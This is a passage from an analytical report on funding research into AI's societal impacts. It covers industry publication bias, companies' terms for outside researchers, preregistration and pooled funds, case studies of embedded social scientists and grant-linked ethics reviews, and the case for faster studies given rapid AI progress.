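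Standard quality checks didn't explain the gap. Company-funded trials did about as well as other trials on most of them, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A sponsor can get a more favorable result without breaking any methodological rule, for instance by testing its drug against a weak competitor or too low a dose of a strong one.

A company can also leave results unpublished. Turner and colleagues (2008) could count these cases because companies had to register their antidepressant trials with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 74 trials, the agency considered 38 positive, and companies published 37 of them. Of the other 36, which the agency considered negative or questionable, companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read every published paper would have thought that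 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the agency considered 51% of all the trials positive.

These numbers don't apply directly to AI. A drug trial usually has one main result, and the sponsor wants it to be positive. An AI company's preferred result is less clear. A study showing that its model can replace accountants may please customers and alarm politicians. Alarm can also benefit the company. According to eWeek, David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favour it. So readers can't correct for the bias by assuming that the truth is a little worse than the company admits.

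The warning about missing studies applies much better to AI companies. Turner could count the unpublished trials only because a regulator kept a list, and no regulator keeps one for AI companies' research on their users. Saunders's five OpenAI projects became known because people talked to a reporter.

### The terms OpenAI offers outsiders

OpenAI has published terms for two programmes that fund outside research. In June 2026, it announced the Economic Research Exchange, which gives economists money and access to data on how people use its products (OpenAI, 2026). In September, it set out the terms of its grants for research on how AI affects teenagers.

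| | Teen development grants | Economic Research Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Mostly the researchers' own | OpenAI's usage data under a non-disclosure agreement, without conversations |
| Early findings | Interim report to OpenAI in early 2027 | Shared with OpenAI's economists along the way |
| Publication | Strongly encouraged, not required | Through an agreed OpenAI review |
| Independence | One of ten criteria for selection | Promised for study design and analysis |
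| Preference in selection | May favour work on ChatGPT | Must fit the economists' priority questions |

Economists who want OpenAI's data have to accept a review before they publish, while researchers who bring their own data on teenagers face no stated review. The review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are limited and fairly easy to define. "Appropriate context" could mean adding a sentence about sample size or delaying a paper on layoffs until the company can announce a retraining scheme alongside it.

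The terms for the teenager grants include some safeguards. Applicants must disclose industry funding and other conflicts of interest, and reviewers are supposed to judge whether readers could trust a project's results, including any that make AI products look bad. That is a better standard than most companies publicly state for their grants.

But the reviewers are OpenAI's experts and advisers, and they also consider how well a project complements the company's internal research. A proposal to test whether ChatGPT makes shy teenagers avoid their classmates could score well on independence but poorly on fit, and the applicant would never know which decided the outcome. If the reviewers prefer work on ChatGPT, that would be useful because so many teenagers use it, but it would also steer researchers away from companion apps, where the risks may be greater, and make them more dependent on one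 company's cooperation.

The weakest term of the grants is that publication is optional. Grantees must send OpenAI a final report with results and recommendations, but they don't have to make it public. Most academics will want to publish anyway, because their careers depend on it. The papers most likely to go unpublished are dull ones that found no effect, and losing several of those would make AI look more harmful than it is. Requiring every grantee to post the final report online within six months would cost almost nothing.

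In both programmes, researchers sign the binding agreements after selection, so the final terms may be stricter or looser than those in the calls.

There are some signs that OpenAI hasn't chosen only friendly economists. One of the 14 projects it lists in the Exchange's first cohort belongs to Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago. His earlier work with Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had made almost no difference to Danish workers' earnings or hours. The Exchange also has an advantage over Meta's election studies, because the visiting researchers or their assistants must do the analysis themselves and so are more likely to notice if half the users are missing from the data.

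### Putting the right to publish in the contract

Outside safety evaluators, who had more bargaining power than any fellow, have recently fought with the companies over publication. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But in private both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that these secrets can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk.

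*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details rather than approving whole reports, and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts.

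Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access much like an employee's and would publish its results. It also said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

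A doctoral student on a four-month fellowship can't negotiate like this, so the protection has to be in the standard contract. Many American universities already refuse agreements that let a sponsor block publication, but accept a short delay so the sponsor can remove confidential information. An AI company could copy that arrangement, with perhaps 30 days to point out errors and the right to remove only personal data and a short list of named secrets, such as how it trains its models. The paper would state where the company had made cuts. The contract should also stop the company from ending the researcher's pay or data access because it dislikes a result.

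Such a clause protects only a study that has begun. It would have done nothing for research that executives declined to start.

### Registering studies in advance

Preregistration means publishing a study's question and planned analysis before seeing the results, so that researchers can't switch unnoticed to whichever measure gave the most favorable result. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large US government-funded heart-disease trials. Of the 30 trials from before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 afterwards. Ordinary care had also improved by then, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, so registration may explain only part of the drop. Because these trials were publicly funded, the drop also suggests that bias toward positive results isn't limited to company research.

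A simple public register of every study AI companies run on users' wellbeing, beliefs or work would probably help even more than detailed analysis plans. Each entry would need only a title, a start date and, later, a result or a reason for stopping. Outsiders could then count the abandoned projects, as Turner did with antidepressant trials.

Companies would look for ways around a register. They constantly test small product changes, and could describe an awkward study as one of these tests. Researchers using exploratory tools like Clio also find things that nobody had thought to ask about. A register could cover such work by listing the dataset and the date, and clearly labeling findings that the researchers hadn't predicted.

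### Pooling the money

Companies can pool their money in a fund that somebody else runs, so that no researcher depends on one sponsor's goodwill. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each provide about half its core budget, and an independent board picks the research. In the late 1990s industry groups attacked two studies linking fine soot to early deaths, because the government had based a stricter rule on them. The institute hired a new team to reanalyse the original data. In 2000 the team confirmed the main findings, and both the government and industry had reason to take the result seriously.

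American tobacco companies show how a shared research fund can fail. In 1954 they promised to pay for independent research on smoking, and their joint council gave scientists hundreds of millions of dollars over the following decades. Outside scientists reviewed the ordinary grants, but much of the money went to respectable research that had little to do with whether cigarettes kill people. The companies' lawyers chose a separate set of "special projects".

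An AI fund would therefore need a board that the companies can't dismiss, some public or charitable money, and a written duty to study the harms of the companies' products. It would also need to be paid several years in advance, since a company that can withdraw next year still has influence. Even a well-run fund can't make a company hand over data, as the foundations behind Social Science One discovered.

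### A legal right to the data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act addresses that problem by requiring large online platforms and search engines to share internal data with researchers approved by a national regulator. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. Their study must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to minors, elections and mental health.

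The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must then suggest an alternative. It has no right to approve the paper, and researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge.

This is the strongest remedy on paper, but it has limits. The law covers platforms and search engines, and chatbots don't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well over the threshold for designation, but researchers could use Article 40 only after the Commission designated the service, and the designation might cover only the search feature. Claude and smaller companion apps might not be covered at all. Companies will probably cite trade secrets often. They may also resist, as X did. In December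 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Researchers also have to know what data to ask for. An outsider may not realise that a company records how often teenagers return to a chatbot after midnight. Former employees would therefore be valuable colleagues, and a residency at a company could usefully train someone who later requests the same data by law.

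Many good studies don't need company data. Zhao and colleagues, for example, only had to recruit chatbot users and ask them to stop using chatbots. Charities with no stake in an AI company could spend their limited money on such experiments, especially on subjects a company would least want written about.

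## Do fellowships, residencies and grants change what gets built or decided?

Fellowships help people publish and stay in research, though probably less than the programmes' own figures suggest. Few programmes report whether anybody made a different decision because of the work. The clearest changes came from social scientists who spent weeks in laboratories questioning the staff, and from a Stanford scheme that withholds grant money until applicants have answered a panel's concerns. Most of these changes were small, and most of the evidence comes from people who ran or took part in the schemes. Asking engineers to foresee the social effects of their own work is much cheaper, but they do it poorly without help.

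The cost argument for early research depends on changed decisions, but papers and careers are easier to count, so programmes mostly report those.

### Papers and careers

Anthropic says that over 80% of the fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers, and that between a quarter and a half of its earlier fellows received full-time job offers. CAIS credits its 2023 fellowship for philosophers with more than 25 papers, a special issue of a leading journal, several workshops and a forthcoming book from Oxford University Press.

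These totals are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because both programmes chose people who were likely to do well anyway. Academic philosophers write papers as part of their job, so CAIS's fellows would have written some that year without a fellowship. The fellowship's main achievement may have been getting them to write about AI, which a count of papers can't measure. The job offers are even harder to interpret, since Anthropic might have found some of the same people through an ordinary advertisement. Anthropic's figures also come from a time when its fellowship was mainly for AI safety research, so they may not apply to economists and sociologists.

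A better test compares people who narrowly won funding with people who narrowly missed it. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) does this for people who applied for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. Reviewers score each application, and the agency mostly funds those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are about equally promising, so any later gap between them probably comes from the award. The winners published about one more paper over the next five years, an increase of 20%. That implies about five papers without the fellowship and six with it, so counting all of a fellow's papers as results of the fellowship would overstate its effect about six times.

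Careers show a similar pattern. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) studied people who applied for the same fellowships between 1996 and 2008. The agency didn't always fund applications in order of score, which weakens a comparison of applicants just above and below the funding cutoff, so the researchers matched winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. A fellowship raised the chance of later winning an R01, the grant that usually marks the start of an independent research career, by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points. Funding 100 applicants would produce about five extra independent researchers. An award cost about $49,000 on average in 2008, so each extra researcher cost roughly $800,000 to $1.1 million.

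Matching can't correct for things the agency's staff knew about an applicant but didn't record. The comparison may also understate the effect of a fellowship in a younger field. Many unsuccessful biomedical applicants could still find postdoctoral work on someone else's grant, whereas a sociologist who doesn't get one of the few fellowships on AI may drop the subject.

AI programmes could run this test at almost no cost. Two years after choosing a cohort, MATS could compare what the people on its waiting list had published with the work of those it only just accepted. The UK AI Security Institute could do the same with researchers it shortlisted but turned down. One cohort would probably be too small to detect a 20% difference, so each programme would need to pool several years. Even then, the comparison would not show whether the funding changed any decisions, since an economist could publish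 good papers on AI and layoffs that no employer or minister reads.

### One fellow's study

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is a good example of what one fellowship can produce. Judy Hanwen Shen carried out the research as an Anthropic fellow, with Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, one of the researchers behind Clio. They studied whether programmers who use AI to do an unfamiliar task still learn the skill involved. The question matters for safety as well as for careers, because people need to be able to find the mistakes in code that AI writes.

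Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used the language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full answer on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. Shen and Tamkin had registered their grading scheme before the experiment.

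Saunders listed this experiment among Anthropic's unflattering results, but some details differ from the newsletter's account. The assistant was a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, not Claude Code. In its summary, Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.39). According to Anthropic's summary, that group scored 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The effect is large either way (d = 0.74, p = 0.01), and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which may be how they learned.

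Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had asked for:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
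| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The table suggests that AI does little harm to people who use it to understand the task. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so more curious participants may have both asked better questions and learned more.

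Paying the experiment's 52 participants $150 each comes to $7,800, a small fraction of the roughly $127,000 that a four-month fellowship place costs. But the experiment was difficult to run. Shen and Tamkin first ran four pilots with a total of 186 people. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. This sort of work takes up much of a four-month fellowship, and it becomes harder as more people rely on AI.

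Other experiments have given mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, help from AI lowered unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. The effect of AI on learning seems to depend heavily on how people use it, as Shen and Tamkin had suspected.

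In its summary of the study, Anthropic advises managers to think about how their engineers will keep learning, but it announces no product changes. It mentions the learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT, which the companies had already built. Anthropic later listed the study as a past project when it advertised for new fellows. The fellowship produced a good paper. If Anthropic made no product changes in response, that may have been right. Redesigning a product because 52 people did badly on a quiz after a short task would have been an overreaction, especially given Contractor and Reyes's result.

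### Social scientists in the laboratory

Residencies bring researchers closer to the people who make decisions. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University first spent 33 months working out how a social scientist could usefully join a laboratory. He then tested whether the method would work elsewhere and in less time, in a project called Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). Ten doctoral students each joined two laboratories, usually in different countries. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the project eventually coordinated 30 such studies in 13 countries, each lasting 12 weeks if possible.

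The method is a structured conversation about a decision a scientist is about to make. The visitor asks what the decision is, what the scientist needs to consider, what the alternatives are, and what would probably follow from each. They return to these questions as new points come up. The visitor isn't supposed to suggest an answer or promote any values (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026, *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*). The hope is that scientists will notice social questions in their own work and act on them voluntarily.

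In *STIR*, an annual report on the project, Fisher and Guston (2012) write that scientists often began by denying that they made decisions at all. The director of one genetics laboratory told a visitor, "We don't really make decisions around here." At the end of one of the exercises, a participant in the same study said, "I guess this really is a decision!"

Some people also changed what they did:

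- After a visitor's talk raised questions about safety, several members of a biology laboratory started wearing their lab coats again.
- An environmental engineer who had called a discussion of waste disposal "a waste of time" soon stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal rubbish. The laboratory held a meeting on whether to treat them as hazardous waste, but couldn't settle the question.
- A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.
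- A researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. Tests of the wet cycle had found none. After the dry cycle came up in one of the conversations, he tested that instead, and the results were much more revealing.

The dishwasher case is the most impressive because it may have exposed a risk to the public that the original experiment would have missed, while the other changes are modest. Fisher and Guston call the changes proofs of concept and don't calculate a success rate. Their evidence comes mainly from the visitors' own observations. Both laboratories in each pair had a visitor, so there was no laboratory without one for comparison. Laboratories that agree to host a social scientist are also probably more open to change than most.

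The 2026 study had similar limits. Five early-career researchers on a German COVID-19 project agreed to 12 weekly sessions, and one dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. The other four changed what they noticed or how they felt more often than they changed what they did. When Yaddanapudi first asked one of them about the social side of the work, the researcher talked about the building's security. By the end, the same person was talking about benefits to society. That could be a real change of outlook, but after three months of such conversations, most people would also know which answers interested the interviewer.

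An AI company could easily try the method. A visitor could sit with a team deciding, for example, whether a chatbot should message users who haven't opened it for a week. The team would have to say what it was trying to achieve, whom the messages might affect and what else it could do. Twelve weeks of a visitor's time would cost a company very little. The main risk is that the team would become more thoughtful but still make the same decision.

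#### The dispute at SynBERC

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), led from Berkeley, gave its social scientists a more ambitious job. The centre was developing ways to build living things from standard genetic parts, and the National Science Foundation granted it about $23.3 million and required it to study the ethical, security and social aspects of its work. In 2006 the anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett set out to design a successor to ELSI there, according to *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, the Center for Genetics and Society's review of their book about the effort. Their approach, which they called "human practices", became one of the centre's main lines of research.

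On paper, this arrangement solved ELSI's main problem, which was that it had no way to reach anyone with power. Rabinow's job was to evaluate the dangers of the centre's research and report to its senior administrators. But he resigned, complaining that the centre was doing too little to prevent a biological disaster. Much of the dispute was about safety and disaster-preparedness guidelines, according to a 2011 news story reposted by GMWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering.

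The case shows how little a requirement to do social research can achieve by itself. The foundation's rule made SynBERC employ people to look for dangers, but they and the centre's scientists could still deadlock over what to do about the dangers they found. Rabinow resigned in protest, so he isn't a neutral witness, and the scientists may have had good reasons to disagree with him.

The STIR visitors avoided this sort of conflict by asking for very little and letting scientists reach their own conclusions. Rabinow wanted rules that would bind a whole centre, which is much closer to what people worried about AI's effects want from an AI company. A resident who hopes to change how a company launches its products should expect the kind of resistance Rabinow described.

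### Grants with a condition attached

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review has more power than either kind of resident, because it can hold up a grant. Applicants to a large AI institute at the university write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. The institute uses scientific merit to pick the proposals it wants to fund. Each of these is then read by at least two members of a panel from departments including medicine, history and computer science.

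The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, according to *ESR*, the paper by the scheme's founders. The panel required a reply from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones. Three of the small projects had to reply more than once. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

One of the large projects was an AI tutor like the one in the earlier example. The panel asked whether schools might use it to replace teachers, and whether the data would represent pupils from different backgrounds. It also warned that if the tutor learned to keep as many pupils as possible, it might focus on those who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to design the tutor on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, a change that is much easier to make at the start of a project than after launch. They also promised to test it with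 diverse groups and consult experts on educational equality.

The panel got a weaker commitment from another team, which wanted to use sensors to measure stress at work. Panelists worried that employers would use the sensors to monitor staff. The team wrote about protecting data during the research, but not about what would happen once a company sold the product. The team eventually agreed to explain the privacy features of its design in its papers, and the panel accepted that.

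The founders surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. Of those, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, rising to 67% among those who had to reply to the panel. All 23 were willing to go through it again. The true share would be about 38% if the review influenced none of the 12 researchers who didn't answer, and about 72% if it influenced all of them. The founders also warn that they didn't measure attitudes beforehand, and that a few people applied for the grants because of the review.

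The survey recorded what researchers said about their designs at most a few months later, so it couldn't establish whether they kept their promises. The founders planned to check this in each project's annual report, which would be better evidence. They also noticed that panel members tended to act as referees rather than coaches, and that nobody from the affected communities sat on the panel.

### Asking technical researchers to foresee the effects

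A funder could save the cost of a panel by asking technical researchers to predict the effects of their work. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which a British research council tried this with nanoscience. Grant applicants had to list any environmental, health, social or other effects their work might have, along with any ethical concerns.

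Very few applicants mentioned effects on the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety. In interviews, these applicants said they had no guidance on how to assess wider effects and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other fields. So teams still needed people who study society, and the form mainly showed which teams already had them.

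AI researchers had a similar experience in 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers...* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2025) cites a later analysis by Ashurst and others, which found that the statements were uneven in quality. In 2021 the organisers relaxed the rule and moved the question into a general checklist.

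The same conference also had a stronger procedure. Reviewers could flag a paper that raised ethical concerns, and if its science was strong, a group of ethics advisers would examine it. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revised their statements or removed problematic data. These were a handful of the thousands of papers the conference receives, but the review had consequences for the researchers. The advisers examined papers only after the research was finished, so they could keep a paper out of the conference but couldn't change what the researchers had chosen to study.

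Prunkl and colleagues see some benefits in the statements. Technical researchers know the limits of their systems best, and writing about consequences every year could gradually change what they choose to study. But a bad statement can give readers a false sense of security, and researchers who resent the task may come to think of ethics as paperwork.

People who work in industry have further reasons to write poor impact statements. Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 computing researchers at technology companies and found that workplace cultures often put innovation and speed first. Some researchers misunderstood what societal impact meant, and companies gave them few tools for assessing it. The team then worked with those researchers and 16 other people with relevant experience to design a form with more detailed prompts, which 15 interns tried for a week. A better form might well produce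 better statements, but it wouldn't give engineers more time before a launch or evidence of how the product affects people.

### When findings reached a decision

Findings changed decisions most often when they reached someone who could still make the decision. The environmental engineer could stop throwing nanomaterials in the rubbish that week, and the tutor's designers hadn't built it yet. The staff who used Clio could remove a network of spam accounts as soon as they saw it. By contrast, a NeurIPS author who noticed a danger while writing the required statement had already done the research.

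It also mattered whether the change suited the person who had to make it. A year and a half after one STIR study, the laboratory's director said that only some of the changes had lasted, and thought they were the ones that fitted a student's own reasons for doing the research. Clio fits this pattern, since catching spammers was already the safety staff's job. A company will probably act on a finding that helps it catch abuse or improve its product, whoever paid for the study. It has much less reason to act on one that would lose it users, such as evidence that a popular feature makes people lonelier.

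Those unwelcome findings need some outside pressure, which Stanford applied by controlling the money. The paper about the Stanford scheme suggests that companies could do the same with whatever their researchers compete for, such as interns or permanent posts. An AI company could also withhold computing time until a team had answered a panel's questions. The panel would need some protection from the executives whose projects it delayed, or it would end up in Rabinow's position.

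Before an ordinary fellowship starts, the funder could ask the fellow and the host to write down one decision that the study might affect, who will make it and when. For a study like Shen and Tamkin's, the decision might be whether a coding assistant should explain its answers by default to people new to a job. A year later, the funder could ask the decision-maker what they decided and whether the study affected the decision. The answers would be subjective, but better evidence than a count of papers.

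Not every project should have to pass this test. Nobody could have predicted which decision Clio's discovery of the spam network would affect, and ELSI's contribution to the law on genetic discrimination took nearly two decades. A funder might ask applicants for half its fellowships to name the decision their work would affect, leave the other half open, and compare the two groups after a few years.

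## Should funders who expect powerful AI soon pay for it?

Funders who expect very powerful AI within a few years have good reason to pay for some societal impacts research, though not the same mix as other funders. They should prefer quick studies, records that nobody can collect later, and questions that are also relevant to catastrophic risks. A five-year study of chatbots and loneliness makes little sense for a funder who expects the world to change completely in two years. People in the AI safety community raise four objections to funding societal impacts research, each of which is partly right: it is too slow, it will happen anyway, AI will soon do it, and the money would do more good if spent on preventing catastrophe.

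### Less time to adapt, and less time to study

Many people who expect powerful AI soon think impact research is better suited to slow change, because powerful AI may arrive before the results do. The LessWrong post argues that fast change strengthens the case for research, since people have less time to adapt. Fast change does increase the need for research, but it also means that more of the change will have happened by the time anyone acts on a finding, and the finding can help only with what remains.

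Suppose a change in working life spreads evenly over ten years and does 100 units of damage if nobody responds. A study takes six months, and employers and officials take another six to act on it. By then a tenth of the damage has happened, so they can prevent at most 90 units. If the change is faster, it does more damage because people have less time to adjust, but the response also comes later in the process:

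| How long the change takes | Damage if nobody responds | Preventable if the response comes after 12 months | Preventable if it comes after 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 90 | 97.5 |
| 2 years | 200 | 100 | 175 |
| 1 year | 300 | 0 | 225 |

The damage figures are invented, but with any similar figures, the slow study gains a little value as change speeds up and then becomes worthless, while the fast one keeps gaining value for much longer. So the author's reply works only if the research speeds up too.

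Current programmes are slow by this standard. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track AI progress for METR by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are largely software, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about 70% during a 12-week fellowship, more than doubles during a four-month one, triples during a six-month project and grows tenfold during a year-long grant.

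The estimate of the doubling time is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

However, society doesn't change as fast as software benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the projected length was 33 times the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times the figure from Google's. Courts and schools probably adopt AI more slowly than either company, so researchers studying them may have longer than the doubling time suggests.

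Funders may also have less time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as showing that capabilities now advance at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI is helping to develop AI. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early results from a different test, at the research group Epoch AI, which found that AI could not yet automate AI R&D.

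Some funders already ask for faster results. CAIS wanted its fellows to produce a substantial interim output by the end of the summer, and would accept a lecture series or a course instead of a paper. Anthropic warns that AI could change society too fast for the usual cycle of grants and journals to keep up, and wants recipients of its economic research fund to publish what they are learning "at key milestones".

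Anthropic also suggests a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands a few job programmes to test how well they would work in a major disruption. Officials who have practised a response may need six weeks to act on a finding instead of six months. But the same fund invites long-running income trials, and school projects that follow pupils into their later jobs. Those projects make sense only if the labour market they study still exists when the results arrive.

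Faster studies can also cover very short periods. Zhao and colleagues kept people away from chatbots for fourteen days at most, and Anthropic's analysis of election-related conversations used one week of data. Working faster leads to more mistakes, so anyone who acts on an early result should choose a step that is easy to reverse, such as changing a chatbot's default settings for a month.

### Will the research happen anyway?

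Some people who expect powerful AI soon say that if AI goes well, research on its impacts will follow on its own. This is already happening to some extent, as AI companies employ economists, governments have funded studies, and academics are keen to write about AI. But none of these groups has much reason to hurry or to study the effects that matter most.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a formal reason to expect companies to spend too little on safety. In Tsoy's model, one company sells an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. The AI company first decides how much to spend on making the AI safer, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can pay for more safety training themselves before competing for customers.

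Suppose an AI company could spend $6 million on safety training that would save ten agencies $1 million each in complaints and fines. If bargaining lets the company collect half the savings through higher fees, it would receive $5 million and lose $1 million. It therefore won't pay for the training, although the industry as a whole would gain $4 million. The agencies, by contrast, generally spend more on safety in total than would maximise the industry's profit, because each can win business by having lower costs than its rivals.

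Tsoy's model covers mistakes such as unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophes. It also concerns spending on safety, whereas a study of users only tells a company what might need fixing. Companies probably have even less incentive to study users than to spend on safety. If a chatbot makes people see less of their friends, the agencies in the example lose nothing, so they won't pay higher fees to prevent it. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, though strict ones cut profits and might slow adoption or drive the AI company out of the market. A law requiring companies to study their users might have a similar effect.

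Governments usually pay for research once voters can see a problem. A minister facing mass layoffs will commission studies within weeks, but no one will protest that people have gradually stopped asking colleagues for help. British inspectors did not survey asbestos workers until 32 years after Lucy Deane's warning.

Academics have more freedom to choose their subjects, but their careers depend on publishing careful papers in good journals, and a late paper helps them as much as an early one. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin's study of Facebook at American colleges, for example, was published 14 years after its survey data ended.

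People who expect slow change can tolerate delays like these. If AI transforms office work over twenty years, a study that appears in the fourth year can still guide most of the response, but if the transformation takes two years, the study will appear after it is over. So people who expect fast change have the least reason to wait for the research to appear by itself.

Safety funders have less reason to pay for economics research, which already has plenty of money, than for research on how people form beliefs. Another million from a safety funder would probably change little in economics, but it would make a noticeable difference to research on beliefs.

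### Could AI do the research later?

If AI will soon be able to do excellent social science, a funder might do better to save the money and buy the same studies for a few dollars in 2028.

AI still falls short of a good human researcher. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results as they would a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

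One of the mistakes would be serious in any research. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A social scientist would make the same mistake if they found that a broken survey link had cut off a fifth of the answers and concluded that people don't like talking about loneliness.

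Epoch repeated the exercise a few weeks later with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for research that has to judge whether people rely on AI too much.

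METR found similar weaknesses. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model quickly when a computer can check the answer, as in programming, but there is no automatic way to check whether a question about family life was worth asking.

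These gaps may not last. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November test, 17 points higher than Fable 5.1's score in October. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. A funder who expects powerful AI by 2028 should assume that AI will be able to do most of the analysis by then.

Even a perfect AI researcher in 2028 couldn't interview people in 2026, though. Suppose a survey in 2028 finds that 30% of adults often feel lonely. Without a figure from 2026, the researcher couldn't tell whether loneliness had risen from 25% or fallen from 35%. It would have to ask people how lonely they remember being, and people remember such things badly.

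Some evidence will survive without funders' help. Tax offices keep payroll records, courts keep judgments, and a future AI could read millions of them in a day. Chatbot companies hold records of conversations, but they may delete them or refuse to share them. Nobody keeps a record of how junior court translators learn from senior ones, or of how a class of twelve-year-olds writes before it starts using an AI tutor, so somebody has to go and observe them.

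Comparison groups also disappear. To test life without AI, researchers need people who can go without it, and Shen and Tamkin already had trouble finding them. By 2028, people who don't use AI may differ so much from everyone else that researchers would learn little from comparing the two groups.

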